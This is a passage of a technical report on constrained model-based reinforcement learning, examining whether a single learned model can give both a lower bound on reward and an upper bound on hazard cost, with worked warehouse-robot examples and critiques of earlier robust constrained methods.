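# Bounding both reward and hazard cost with one learned model

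## What the two guarantees are and what a learned model can say about them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. In the model-based kind, the agent first learns a model of its surroundings, which predicts the next situation from the current one and the chosen action. It then tries out its behaviour inside that model, where mistakes hurt nobody and simulated experience is easy to generate. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent systems, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, that update their behaviour using only simulated experience.

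Many tasks involve harm as well as reward. A delivery robot that hurries, for example, may run into people. Before deploying it, its designer will want guarantees that the real reward will be at least some stated amount and that the real harm will be at most another. Both guarantees must be derived from a model that is wrong in places, and the same error can make the reward guarantee cautious but the harm guarantee false.

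### A robot with a budget

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels between shelves. Its state $s$ consists of its position and speed and the positions of the people nearby, and its action $a$ is its speed and heading for the next moment. The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. The robot receives a reward $r(s,a)$ of 1 for each parcel it delivers and a hazard cost $c(s,a)$ of 1 for each step in which it moves within half a metre of a person. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0\le\gamma<1$, makes later steps count for less by multiplying the reward and cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, roughly the next hundred steps matter.

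The return and the cost of a policy are then two expected sums over the random paths that $\pi$ produces under $P$:

$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Adding a budget $b$, the largest cost the designer will accept, gives a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. ("Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.) The task is to maximize $J_r(\pi,P)$ subject to $J_c(\pi,P)\le b$.

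The budget limits the average cost across runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a budget of 25 and a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The policy satisfies the constraint because its mean cost is 10, even though those ten runs each reach four times the budget. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the cost at the worst moment of a run, for settings where a single severe violation is a catastrophe. The guarantees discussed from here on concern expected cost, and protecting against occasional high-cost runs requires a different constraint.

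The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian subtracts cost from return at a weight $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and the solver looks for

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi,P)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi,P)-b\big),$$

the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as typical. With $\lambda=3$, one step too close to a person cancels three parcels. In practice the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note, pricing loses nothing in an ordinary constrained MDP if Slater's condition holds, meaning that at least one policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. The min-max problem and the constrained problem then have the same value.

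### Fitting the model

All of this presupposes the real dynamics, which we can write $P^\ast$ and which the agent does not know. What it has is a log of transitions $(s_i,a_i,s'_i)$. The standard recipe, maximum likelihood, picks the model under which that log is most probable:

$$\hat P=\arg\max_{P}\sum_i \log P(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i).$$

With a small number of discrete states, the model is a table of frequencies, as in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025). Each entry is the number of times $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$, divided by the number of times the agent tried $a$ in $s$. If the robot has entered an aisle 200 times and a person stepped out on 20 of them, the estimated probability is 0.10. With cameras and continuous motion, a neural network replaces the table. In both cases $\hat P$ is the nominal model, which is not deliberately optimistic or pessimistic.

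An unbiased estimate can still be wrong. The standard error on the 0.10 estimate is about 0.02, so the data are quite compatible with a real chance of 0.14. In that case, the real cost of using the aisle could be about 40 per cent higher than the model's figure.

Two measures of the distance between a distribution $P$ and the nominal $\hat P$ come up constantly. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio:

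$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s')-\hat P(s')\big|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}P(s')\log\frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}.$$

For the aisle, where the probability is 0.14 under $P$ and 0.10 under $\hat P$, total variation is 0.04 and KL divergence is 0.0080. KL divergence is not symmetric (it is 0.0073 in the other direction), and it is infinite whenever $P$ allows something that $\hat P$ rules out. This matters for rare hazards, because if no forklift appears in the log, a frequency table gives forklifts probability zero, and so does every model at finite KL divergence from it. A model at a small total variation distance from the table can still give forklifts a positive probability.

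### Why the model's figures are not bounds

Running a policy in $\hat P$ yields the estimates $J_r(\pi,\hat P)$ and $J_c(\pi,\hat P)$, each of which can be higher or lower than the true value. For reward, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that the expected return under the learned model, which most earlier methods maximize, is not a lower bound on the real one.

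Theory does limit the gap. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a modern version of the classic result, the simulation lemma:

$$\big|J_r(\pi,\hat P)-J_r(\pi,P^\ast)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_m}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, $\epsilon_m$ bounds the average KL divergence from the real dynamics to the model on the logged situations, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The same inequality holds for cost with $c$ in place of $r$. So we could in principle get both guarantees from one neutral model if we subtract the right-hand side from the return and add its counterpart to the cost.

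The right-hand side can be too large to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is about 14,000 times $R_{\max}$, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. Even for a policy identical to the one in the log, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_m$ is below about 0.0002, and the modest error in the aisle was 0.008. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound on 525 artificial configurations where they knew the model's errors exactly. It held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap.

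Optimization makes matters worse because it tends to select policies that the model overrates. Suppose ten routes are each truly worth 50 parcels, and the model estimates each with an independent error of standard deviation 5. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be about 57.7 on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this effect, commonly called the optimizer's curse, from Jensen's inequality. The cost constraint has a similar problem, since a route that is slightly over budget passes only if the model underestimates its cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) proposes a learned correction for this error. A larger fixed margin is not always safer. When a constant replaced the learned correction in one of the paper's tests, a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant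 of 3.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) also proves that the winner's curse can persist even with accurate models, randomized data and separate samples for choosing and judging the policy. A bias that is small on the historical data can become large on the cases to which the new policy gives more weight. The paper simulates a real problem, matching refugees to cities, in a version where no policy could beat random assignment. Model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent.

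A learned model can be wrong about which of two policies is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a pair of dynamics exploitable if one ranks policy $\pi$ strictly above $\pi'$ and the other ranks them the opposite way. It proves that on any reasonably rich set of policies every pair is exploitable, apart from pairs that rank all policies identically and cases where all policies tie. The largest possible reversal depends on the horizon. For the aisle's total variation of 0.04, with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's tight formula gives about 2.6 out of a maximum return of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$, and about 80 out of 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. *Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some reassurance at short horizons. It reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated pendulum task, probably because its planner looks a short way ahead and replans at every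 step.

Part of the problem is called objective mismatch: a model is fitted to maximize likelihood but used to maximize reward, and improving the likelihood does not always improve the reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) altered the last layer of a trained model for cartpole, a pole-balancing task, so that its likelihood rose slightly while the reward fell from 176 to 98.

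### The two inequalities

What the designer wants, for the one policy that will run, is a pair of numbers $L$ and $U$ such that

$$J_r(\pi,P^\ast)\ge L\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\le U,$$

with $U$ no larger than the budget $b$. Since the data are random, each inequality can only hold with some stated probability, and the chances of failure add up: two separate 95 per cent guarantees secure the pair at 90 per cent.

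A pessimistic estimate errs toward the worse outcome, so it is too low for return and too high for cost. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses the word this way, defining the pessimistic cost of an algorithm as an upper bound. Some methods replace cost with a safety reward, the maximum possible cost minus the actual cost, so that a pessimistic estimate is low for both quantities. If cost per step never exceeds $c_{\max}$, a lower bound $\ell$ on the discounted sum of safety reward gives an upper bound on discounted cost, $U=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)-\ell$.

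Relabelling makes the algebra uniform, but it does not make one model pessimistic about both reward and cost, because any change to the model's probabilities affects both predictions. If the model exaggerates how often the robot stalls, its predicted return falls, as caution requires. But its predicted cost also falls, because a stalled robot does not approach people, and a cautious estimate of cost should be high. Ganguly and Ghosh give a clearer example. In their nominal model, the start state leads with equal probability to a state that gives reward or to one that gives "utility", a credit for safety. Shifting probability away from the first state lowers return but raises utility, so no single shift gives the lowest value of both.

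### Three ways to get a bound

One approach is to use a biased model and correct for its bias. At each imagined step, Eysenbach and colleagues add the correction $\log\big(P^\ast(s'\mid s,a)/q(s'\mid s,a)\big)$ to a logarithm of the reward, where $P^\ast$ is the real transition probability and $q$ is the model's. The correction is negative whenever the model makes a transition more likely than it really is. They prove that the total is a lower bound on the logarithm of the real return for any model and any policy, provided rewards are positive. Even an optimistic model therefore gives a valid bound, and their method trains such a model jointly with the policy. But $P^\ast$ is unknown, so a classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones has to estimate the ratio, and the theorem holds only if that classifier is optimal.

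Another method keeps the nominal model unchanged and penalizes uncertainty. Let $u(s,a)$ measure the model's uncertainty, for instance by how much several models fitted to the same data disagree. The agent then plans with $r-\kappa_r u$ as the reward and $c+\kappa_c u$ as the cost, where the weights $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_c$ set how heavily uncertainty counts. The signs differ because a pessimistic estimate is low for reward and high for cost. The results are bounds only if the penalties are large enough to cover the model's errors. Uncertainty also cannot replace a hazard signal. In the navigation task of *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), where the robot sensed its surroundings by laser, the model's uncertainty was highest in open space and low around obstacles it had already tracked. Penalizing uncertainty made the planner avoid open space and choose narrow corridors, and collisions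 increased.

The remaining device is to consider every model that the data have not ruled out. These form the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, and the bounds are the extremes over it:

$$L=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,P),\qquad U=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,P).$$

The model that attains the minimum is the reward-worst model for that policy, and the one that attains the maximum is the cost-worst model; in general, they are different. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the common picture of a game in which the designer picks a policy and an adversary, "Nature", then picks the dynamics. If $\mathcal P$ contains the real dynamics with probability 95 per cent, both bounds hold together with at least that probability. There is no second failure probability to add, because both bounds rely on the same set.

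Most work builds the set from separate pieces, one for each state and action:

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a},\qquad \mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{p:\;D\big(p,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le\rho\big\},$$

where $D$ is a distance such as total variation or KL divergence and $\rho$ is the radius. Such a set is rectangular: nature chooses separately at each state and action, and a choice in one place does not restrict the choice in another. (A looser variant lets nature choose separately at each state, but jointly across the actions there.) *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the KL version and warns that results for one kind of set may not carry over to another.

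Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible because a solver can find the worst case one state and action at a time and work backwards. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even deciding whether a policy's worst-case return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems. But rectangularity also makes the result more cautious. For example, even if a warehouse floor can only be wet everywhere or dry everywhere, a rectangular set also contains the model in which it is wet only where the robot needs to brake.

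## Testing whether pessimism about reward hides cost

A model that is deliberately pessimistic about reward can either overestimate or underestimate cost. The direction of the error depends on how much reward lies near the hazards, and a problem small enough to solve by hand can illustrate every case.

### One action with three outcomes

Suppose the robot has a single action, "go", which ends the run in one of three ways. The robot takes a fast lane through a hazard (reward 10, cost 1), takes a slow lane (reward 5, cost 0) or gets stuck (reward 0, cost 0). The nominal model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the expected return is $0.3\times10+0.5\times5=5.5$ and the expected cost is $0.3$.

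The true dynamics may differ from the nominal model by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, meaning that up to 0.1 of the probability moves between outcomes. Many papers instead state the radius as an L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences in probability. This is twice as large, here 0.2, because it counts moved probability both where it leaves and where it arrives. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) derives the L1 radius from the amount of data with a Hoeffding bound, which limits how far observed frequencies can differ from true probabilities at a given confidence level. For one action with three outcomes, at 95 per cent confidence, the bound shrinks to 0.2 after about 250 logged attempts.

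The lowest return comes from moving 0.1 of probability from the fast lane to getting stuck. This reward-worst model has probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and a return of 4.5, which is a valid lower bound. Its cost is 0.2, a third below the nominal cost. The cost-worst model instead moves 0.1 of probability into the fast lane, which gives a cost of 0.4.

With a budget of 0.35, "go" passes under both models, by 0.15 under the reward-worst model and by 0.05 under the nominal model, although its real cost may be over budget. With a budget of 0.25, "go" fails under the nominal model but still passes under the reward-worst model.

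The cost-worst model is just as unreliable for predicting return. Its extra 0.1 can come from the slow lane or from getting stuck, since both have zero hazard cost, so its return is 6.0 or 6.5. Both figures are above the nominal 5.5, and a designer who promised either one might get 4.5.

Now leave the probabilities and costs alone and change only the reward in the hazard lane:

| Reward in the hazard lane | Reward-worst model (fast, slow, stuck) | Nominal return | Worst return | Cost in the reward-worst model | Highest possible cost |
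|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the hazard lane's reward is 2, the slow lane is the best outcome for reward and getting stuck is still the worst. The model that lowers return the most therefore moves probability from the slow lane to getting stuck and leaves the hazard at its nominal probability. When the hazard lane's reward is −1, that lane is the worst outcome for both reward and cost, so a single model gives both the lowest return and the highest cost.

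### When one model is worst for both

In a longer task, a next state matters because of everything that follows from it. Let $V_r(s')$ be the return from $s'$ onward and $V_c(s')$ the cost from $s'$ onward. Moving a probability $\varepsilon$ from next state $i$ to next state $j$ changes the predicted return by $\gamma\varepsilon\,(V_r(j)-V_r(i))$ and the predicted cost by $\gamma\varepsilon\,(V_c(j)-V_c(i))$. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) similarly splits the gap between imagined and real cost into the error in the current step's cost and the error in the next state, which matters only through its effect on the remaining cost.

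The return falls as far as an L1 set allows when probability moves from the next state with the highest $V_r$ to the one with the lowest. If the highest state runs out of probability, the rest comes from the next highest. The cost rises as far as the set allows when probability moves from the state with the lowest $V_c$ to the one with the highest. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives this upward version as an algorithm.

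The rule uses only the order of the values. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the order is enough. Number the $S$ next states so that $V(1)\le V(2)\le\dots\le V(S)$, and let $F_k=p_1+\dots+p_k$ be the probability of landing in one of the $k$ lowest. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i V(i)=V(S)-\sum_{k=1}^{S-1}\big(V(k+1)-V(k)\big)F_k .$$

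Every difference in the sum is zero or positive, so the expected value is lowest when each $F_k$ is as large as possible. If no more than $\sigma$ of probability may move, $F_k$ can be at most $\min(1,\hat F_k+\sigma)$, where $\hat F_k$ is the nominal figure. The sorting rule reaches all these limits at once. Since the limits do not depend on the sizes of the differences, the same distribution is worst for every set of values with that order.

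Maximizing cost is the same as minimizing $-V_c$, so one model is worst for both reward and cost if the next states rank in opposite orders by reward value and by cost value, with ties broken either way. This means that no next state can have both a higher reward value and a higher cost value than another. The fast lane violates this condition when its reward is 10 or 2, because both of its values are then higher than those of "stuck", but not when its reward is −1.

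Over many steps, the condition must hold at every state and action the policy uses, with $V_r$ taken from the model that gives the lowest reward and $V_c$ from the model that gives the highest cost. If it does, rectangularity lets us combine the shared choices into one model that gives both the lowest reward and the highest cost.

The condition is sufficient, but a weaker one may be enough in a particular case. When the shift is small, only the ends of the two rankings matter, namely the state that loses probability and the state that gains it. A larger shift also involves states in the middle. In the version with a reward of 2 in the hazard lane, if there is so little data that 0.6 of probability may move, the rule takes 0.5 from the slow lane, emptying it, and 0.1 from the fast lane. Cost in the reward-worst model then drops from 0.3 to 0.2, a conflict that did not occur with plenty of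 data.

Whether order is enough also depends on the shape of the set. Zhong and Ye show that it is enough for interval sets, which put a lower and an upper limit on each probability. It is not enough for KL sets, because the worst distribution scales each nominal probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the state's value, so the sizes of the differences matter. In the version with a reward of −1 and a KL radius of 0.0226, which is just large enough for the cost to reach 0.4, the reward-worst model raises the cost only to about 0.37.

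### Running the test

Checking every pair of next states is tedious in a large problem, and the condition can fail in places that hardly matter. Comparing three costs for the policy is easier.

1. Find the reward-worst model. Start from the nominal model, solve for $V_r$, re-sort the next states, move the probability, and repeat until nothing changes. Zhong and Ye prove that this procedure ends with the exact worst case, and that for a fixed discount factor the work grows only polynomially with the number of states.
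2. Compute the policy's cost in that model. Call it $C_{\text{rw}}$.
3. Compute its cost in the nominal model, $C_0$.
4. Repeat the first step with cost in place of reward, moving probability toward the highest $V_c$. The result is the highest possible cost, $C_{\text{cw}}$.

If $C_{\text{rw}}<C_0$, pessimism about reward is hiding cost. If $C_{\text{rw}}$ lies between $C_0$ and $C_{\text{cw}}$, the reward-worst model hides nothing but does not bound the cost either. Only when $C_{\text{rw}}=C_{\text{cw}}$ can one model serve for both guarantees. Where $C_{\text{cw}}$ is above $C_0$, a single ratio expresses the comparison:

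$$\frac{C_{\text{rw}}-C_0}{C_{\text{cw}}-C_0}.$$

For the three versions of the example it is −1, 0 and 1.

The budget decision depends on $C_{\text{cw}}$ alone. The dangerous case is $C_{\text{rw}}\le b<C_{\text{cw}}$, where a check in the reward-worst model accepts a policy that may be over budget. Computing $C_{\text{cw}}$ already gives the bound, so comparing it with $C_{\text{rw}}$ is mostly useful for judging a system that somebody else built on one pessimistic model, or for deciding whether a second worst-case calculation is worth the extra computation during training.

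Ties can make the result arbitrary. If the hazard lane gave a reward of 5, the same as the slow lane, the reward-worst model could take its 0.1 from either one, and $C_{\text{rw}}$ would be 0.2 or 0.3. The algorithm in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* breaks ties by the numbering of the states, which is unrelated to safety. A sensible rule is to break reward ties in favour of higher cost. The test also covers only one policy at a time, since a new policy changes both sets of values and may reverse their order.

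With neural networks, the uncertainty set is often a handful of models fitted to the same data. The test then only requires running the policy in each model and checking whether the one with the lowest return also has the highest cost. With so few models, the true dynamics may well lie outside the set, so agreement among the models is weak evidence.

The test varies only the transition probabilities, so it cannot detect a hazard that the cost function leaves out or a cost predictor that mislabels a near miss. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that satisfying a cost condition inside a model does not show that the model predicted the real cost correctly or that the condition covered every relevant harm.

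### Where to expect the conflict

The most common pattern is probably the one in the example, where the hazard is on the quickest route. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) uses as its motivating example a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a large fine for a traffic violation or a collision. A model that exaggerates traffic jams would underestimate both the fines and the earnings, just as a model that predicts too many stalls does for the warehouse robot.

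Crashes that end the episode usually work the other way. If every further step would have earned reward, a crash forfeits all of it, so the crash state has the lowest reward value. If it also has the highest cost value, the reward-worst model adds crashes and the two kinds of pessimism agree. There are two exceptions. Some tasks charge a penalty for each step to encourage speed. A crash stops those penalties, which can give the crash state a higher reward value, so the reward-worst model makes crashes rarer. In other tasks, continuing incurs more cost than crashing. Suppose a crash costs 1, while a robot that keeps going incurs an average cost of 0.02 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted cost of continuing is 2, so a model with extra crashes underestimates the cost.

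The third pattern is a model in which the agent stalls before it reaches the hazard. Some methods for learning from a fixed log build this in. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) describes one, MOReL, which adds an artificial state that the agent can never leave. Wherever the model's error exceeds a threshold, the agent goes straight to that state and receives a large penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a similar construction in its theory, with zero reward for any state and action that the log does not cover. Both are pessimistic about reward. But unless the designer gives the artificial state a hazard cost, the agent halts at the edge of the data, and the model assigns no hazard cost to anything beyond the edge, where rare hazards are likely to be.

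One way to meet the ranking condition is to assign the maximum cost $c_{\max}$ at every step in the artificial state, so that the state ranks lowest for reward and highest for cost. This can raise the predicted cost substantially. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the state has a discounted cost of 100, and even a 1 per cent chance of entering it on the next step adds about 1 to the predicted cost.

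L1 sets can produce a stall without any artificial state. If the sorting covers every state in the building, the state with the lowest reward value receives the moved probability at every step. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, notes that if the learned values identify the wrong state, the model will still send the agent there far too often from every state. If that state is a corner with no people nearby, predicted cost falls throughout the building.

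### Early methods that used one worst case for both

The first papers to combine uncertainty sets with a cost budget faced this problem and used a shortcut. The 2020 paper by Russel and colleagues correctly states the goal as optimizing the worst-case objective while keeping the worst-case hazard cost within budget, with each worst case taken separately over the uncertainty set. (The paper minimizes a "cost" where this section maximizes reward, and calls the hazard cost a "constraint cost".) Its Lagrangian therefore contains two different worst-case models.

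When deriving the policy update, Russel and colleagues use one model for both expectations instead of two. They argue that the two kinds of cost are coupled in reality, so their trajectories would not diverge. The designer picks the model according to whether robustness matters more for the objective or for the hazard cost. The published algorithm computes a worst case for the objective only, samples every next state from it, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier according to the hazard cost along that path. In our example, it would compare 0.2 with the budget of 0.35 and lower the multiplier, when the real cost might be 0.4. The algorithm also appears to have a sign error, because it minimizes the expected objective cost over the set, whereas the worst case of a cost is its maximum.

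In 2021, Russel and colleagues restated the method in terms of rewards, where taking the minimum is correct. The appendix now calls the two worst-case models "distinct, independent", but it again selects one set of trajectories by priority. It also allows choosing whichever set gives the higher objective value while satisfying the constraint, which is the less cautious of the two. The main algorithm uses the model that is worst for reward.

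Each guarantee has to hold in every possible model, because the designer does not know which one is real. If the true probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the return is still at least 4.5, as promised, but the cost is double what the reward-worst model predicted. The coupling argument is partly right, because there is only one real world and it produces one stream of rewards and costs. In the example, any model with a cost of 0.4 returns at least 6.0, so no possible model has both a return of 4.5 and a cost of 0.4.

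Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) state in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case models for reward and for the constraint "are not necessarily the same", and they keep both. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also keep both.

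Bossens, however, includes the shortcut in the problem definition. The policy must keep its cost within budget in a single model $P^+$, the one in which its return is lowest. A note adds that $P^+$ may instead be the worst case for cost. This constraint is weaker than the one in the 2020 formulation, because a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the budget elsewhere in the uncertainty set. The paper does criticize the earlier algorithm for covering only one of the two quantities, and proposes using the worst case of the Lagrangian instead.

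It also compares the two choices of $P^+$ in experiments. Two of the tasks are small grids in which some cells carry a hazard cost, each tested under two kinds of disturbance. The score is the return minus 500 for each unit of cost over budget, so higher is better:

| Test | Worst case for reward | Worst case for cost | Nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1, A | −4,826 ± 4,538 | −200 ± 0 | −134 ± 20 |
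| Grid 1, B | −4,751 ± 3,966 | −735 ± 312 | −124 ± 19 |
| Grid 2, A | −276 ± 224 | −31 ± 8 | −259 ± 218 |
| Grid 2, B | −1,825 ± 392 | −1,259 ± 101 | −1,682 ± 421 |

Training against the worst case for reward scored below training with no robustness in every test. We would expect this if the reward-worst model were hiding cost, but the evidence is inconclusive. Bossens designed the grids to favour agents that satisfy constraints robustly. On the first grid, neither worst case produced an agent that found the goal, and on the second, the differences are well within the spread. In a third task, managing a shop's inventory, the order of the two worst cases reversed, with the worst case for reward scoring −3,843 and the worst case for cost −7,812. Bossens attributes the cost-worst model's failure on the first grid to the agent learning paths that avoid the hazard cells but come no closer to the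 goal.

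## Adding cost to an objective that trains model and policy together

A biased model can still give valid guarantees if each imagined run includes a penalty for the difference between the model and reality. Eysenbach and colleagues include this penalty in a single objective that trains the model and the policy together. Their theorem covers only return, but the same argument gives an upper bound on cost. One model can supply both bounds, although they are usually looser than those from two separate models.

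### The bound on return

Let $\tau$ be a whole run, $p(\tau)$ its probability under the real dynamics $P^\ast$ and $q(\tau)$ its probability under the learned model, with the same policy in both. Let $R(\tau)$ be the discounted reward of the run. The real return is the average of $R$ over real runs, and we can also write it as an average over imagined runs by weighting each one by $p/q$. Taking logarithms gives

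$$\log J_r(\pi,P^\ast)=\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\Big].$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. The argument does not require $q$ to be accurate. The policy's action probabilities cancel in the ratio $p/q$, so the correction term $\log(p/q)$ is a sum over steps of $\log\big(P^\ast(s'\mid s,a)/q(s'\mid s,a)\big)$.

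The theorem in the paper uses a version that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize, with a modified reward at each step:

$$\log J_r(\pi,P^\ast)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big((1-\gamma)\log r_t+d_t-(1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)\Big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $d_t$ is that step's part of the correction term.

The factor $1-\gamma$ in front of $\log r$ is missing from the formula Eysenbach and colleagues give for the estimated reward, and from the version in the survey by Wei and colleagues. With a constant reward of 2, $\gamma=0.99$ and a perfect model, the real return is 200 and its logarithm is 5.3. Without the factor, the supposed lower bound on that logarithm is 69.

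Since $P^\ast$ is unknown, a classifier must estimate the ratio. It trains on pairs of transitions that share a logged state and action, with one next state from the log and the other from the model. An optimal classifier assigns probability $C = P^\ast/(P^\ast+q)$ to "real", so $C/(1-C)$ is the ratio we need. In the aisle example, a person steps out with a real probability of 0.14 and a modelled one of 0.10. The optimal classifier outputs 0.583 when a person appears, which gives a correction of $\log 1.4=0.34$, and slightly less than 0.5 when nobody does, which gives −0.045. Averaged over the model's own predictions, the correction is −0.0073, which is the negative of the KL divergence from the model to the real dynamics.

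The policy learns from imagined transitions with the modified reward. The model learns to produce next states that have a high value and that the classifier takes for real. This makes the model optimistic. Over whole runs, the best model for the bound is

$$q_r(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{J_r(\pi,P^\ast)},$$

so a run that earns twice as much becomes twice as likely relative to the others. Recall the robot whose one action leads to a fast lane through a hazard (reward 10, cost 1), a slow lane (reward 5) or getting stuck, and suppose the nominal probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 are the real ones. The best model then has probabilities 0.545, 0.455 and 0. It predicts a return of 7.7, when the real return is 5.5. The correction removes the excess exactly. It multiplies the fast lane's reward by $0.3/0.545=0.55$ and the slow lane's by $0.5/0.455=1.1$, which makes both 5.5.

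Eysenbach and colleagues observed this optimism in trained models. In a grid world where noise pushed the agent equally in every direction, the learned noise pushed it toward the goal. In a simulated running task, the model made the agent more likely to stay upright after tripping. That may help a policy learn to run, but if falls carried a hazard cost, the model would predict too few of them.

### From return to cost

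No method published in 2025 or 2026 appears to add a cost constraint to this kind of objective. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) comes fairly close. It addresses objective mismatch with one latent model that has separate outputs for reward and cost, and it penalizes cost with a Lagrangian, but it does not bound the real value of either. *SafeDojo* (2026) also separates reward from cost when it trains a robot policy inside a video-predicting model. Other work adds constraints to control as probabilistic inference, the framework from which the bound on return comes. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) adds cost variables but assumes deterministic dynamics, and *Approximate constrained stochastic optimal control via parameterized input inference* (2025) adds inequality constraints on states and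 controls. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* includes no joint bound of this kind in its table of representative defences. This report therefore derives the cost results below from the inequality for return, and nobody seems to have tested them at scale.

The obvious step is to put cost where reward was. This gives

$$\log J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\ge\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log C(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\Big],$$

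where $C(\tau)$ is the discounted cost of the run. The inequality is true but points the wrong way, because it says that the real cost is at least some amount. Its one use is to reject policies: if the lower bound is above the budget, the policy is certainly unsafe.

For a guarantee we need the safety reward. For a whole run it is $S(\tau)=C_{\max}-C(\tau)$, where $C_{\max}=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest discounted cost a run can have. Applying the inequality to $S$ and then solving for cost gives

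$$J_c(\pi,P^\ast)\;\le\;C_{\max}-\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log S(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\Big]\Big).$$

This upper bound also holds for any model, including one trained only to make reward look high. A single model can therefore bound both return and cost, as long as each bound includes the full correction. The correction depends on the dynamics, not on whether we are summing reward or cost, so one classifier per model is enough. A training objective that is a weighted sum of the two, with weight $w$ on the safety part, should include the correction $1+w$ times. If it is included only once, the objective is no longer a weighted sum of two bounds, although the separate bounds remain valid if each is computed afterwards with its own correction.

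### Two guarantees from one model

A valid bound can still be useless. Write $L_r$ and $L_s$ for the right-hand sides of the whole-run inequalities for return and safety reward, before exponentiating. Substituting $q_r$ into the first shows exactly how much it loses:

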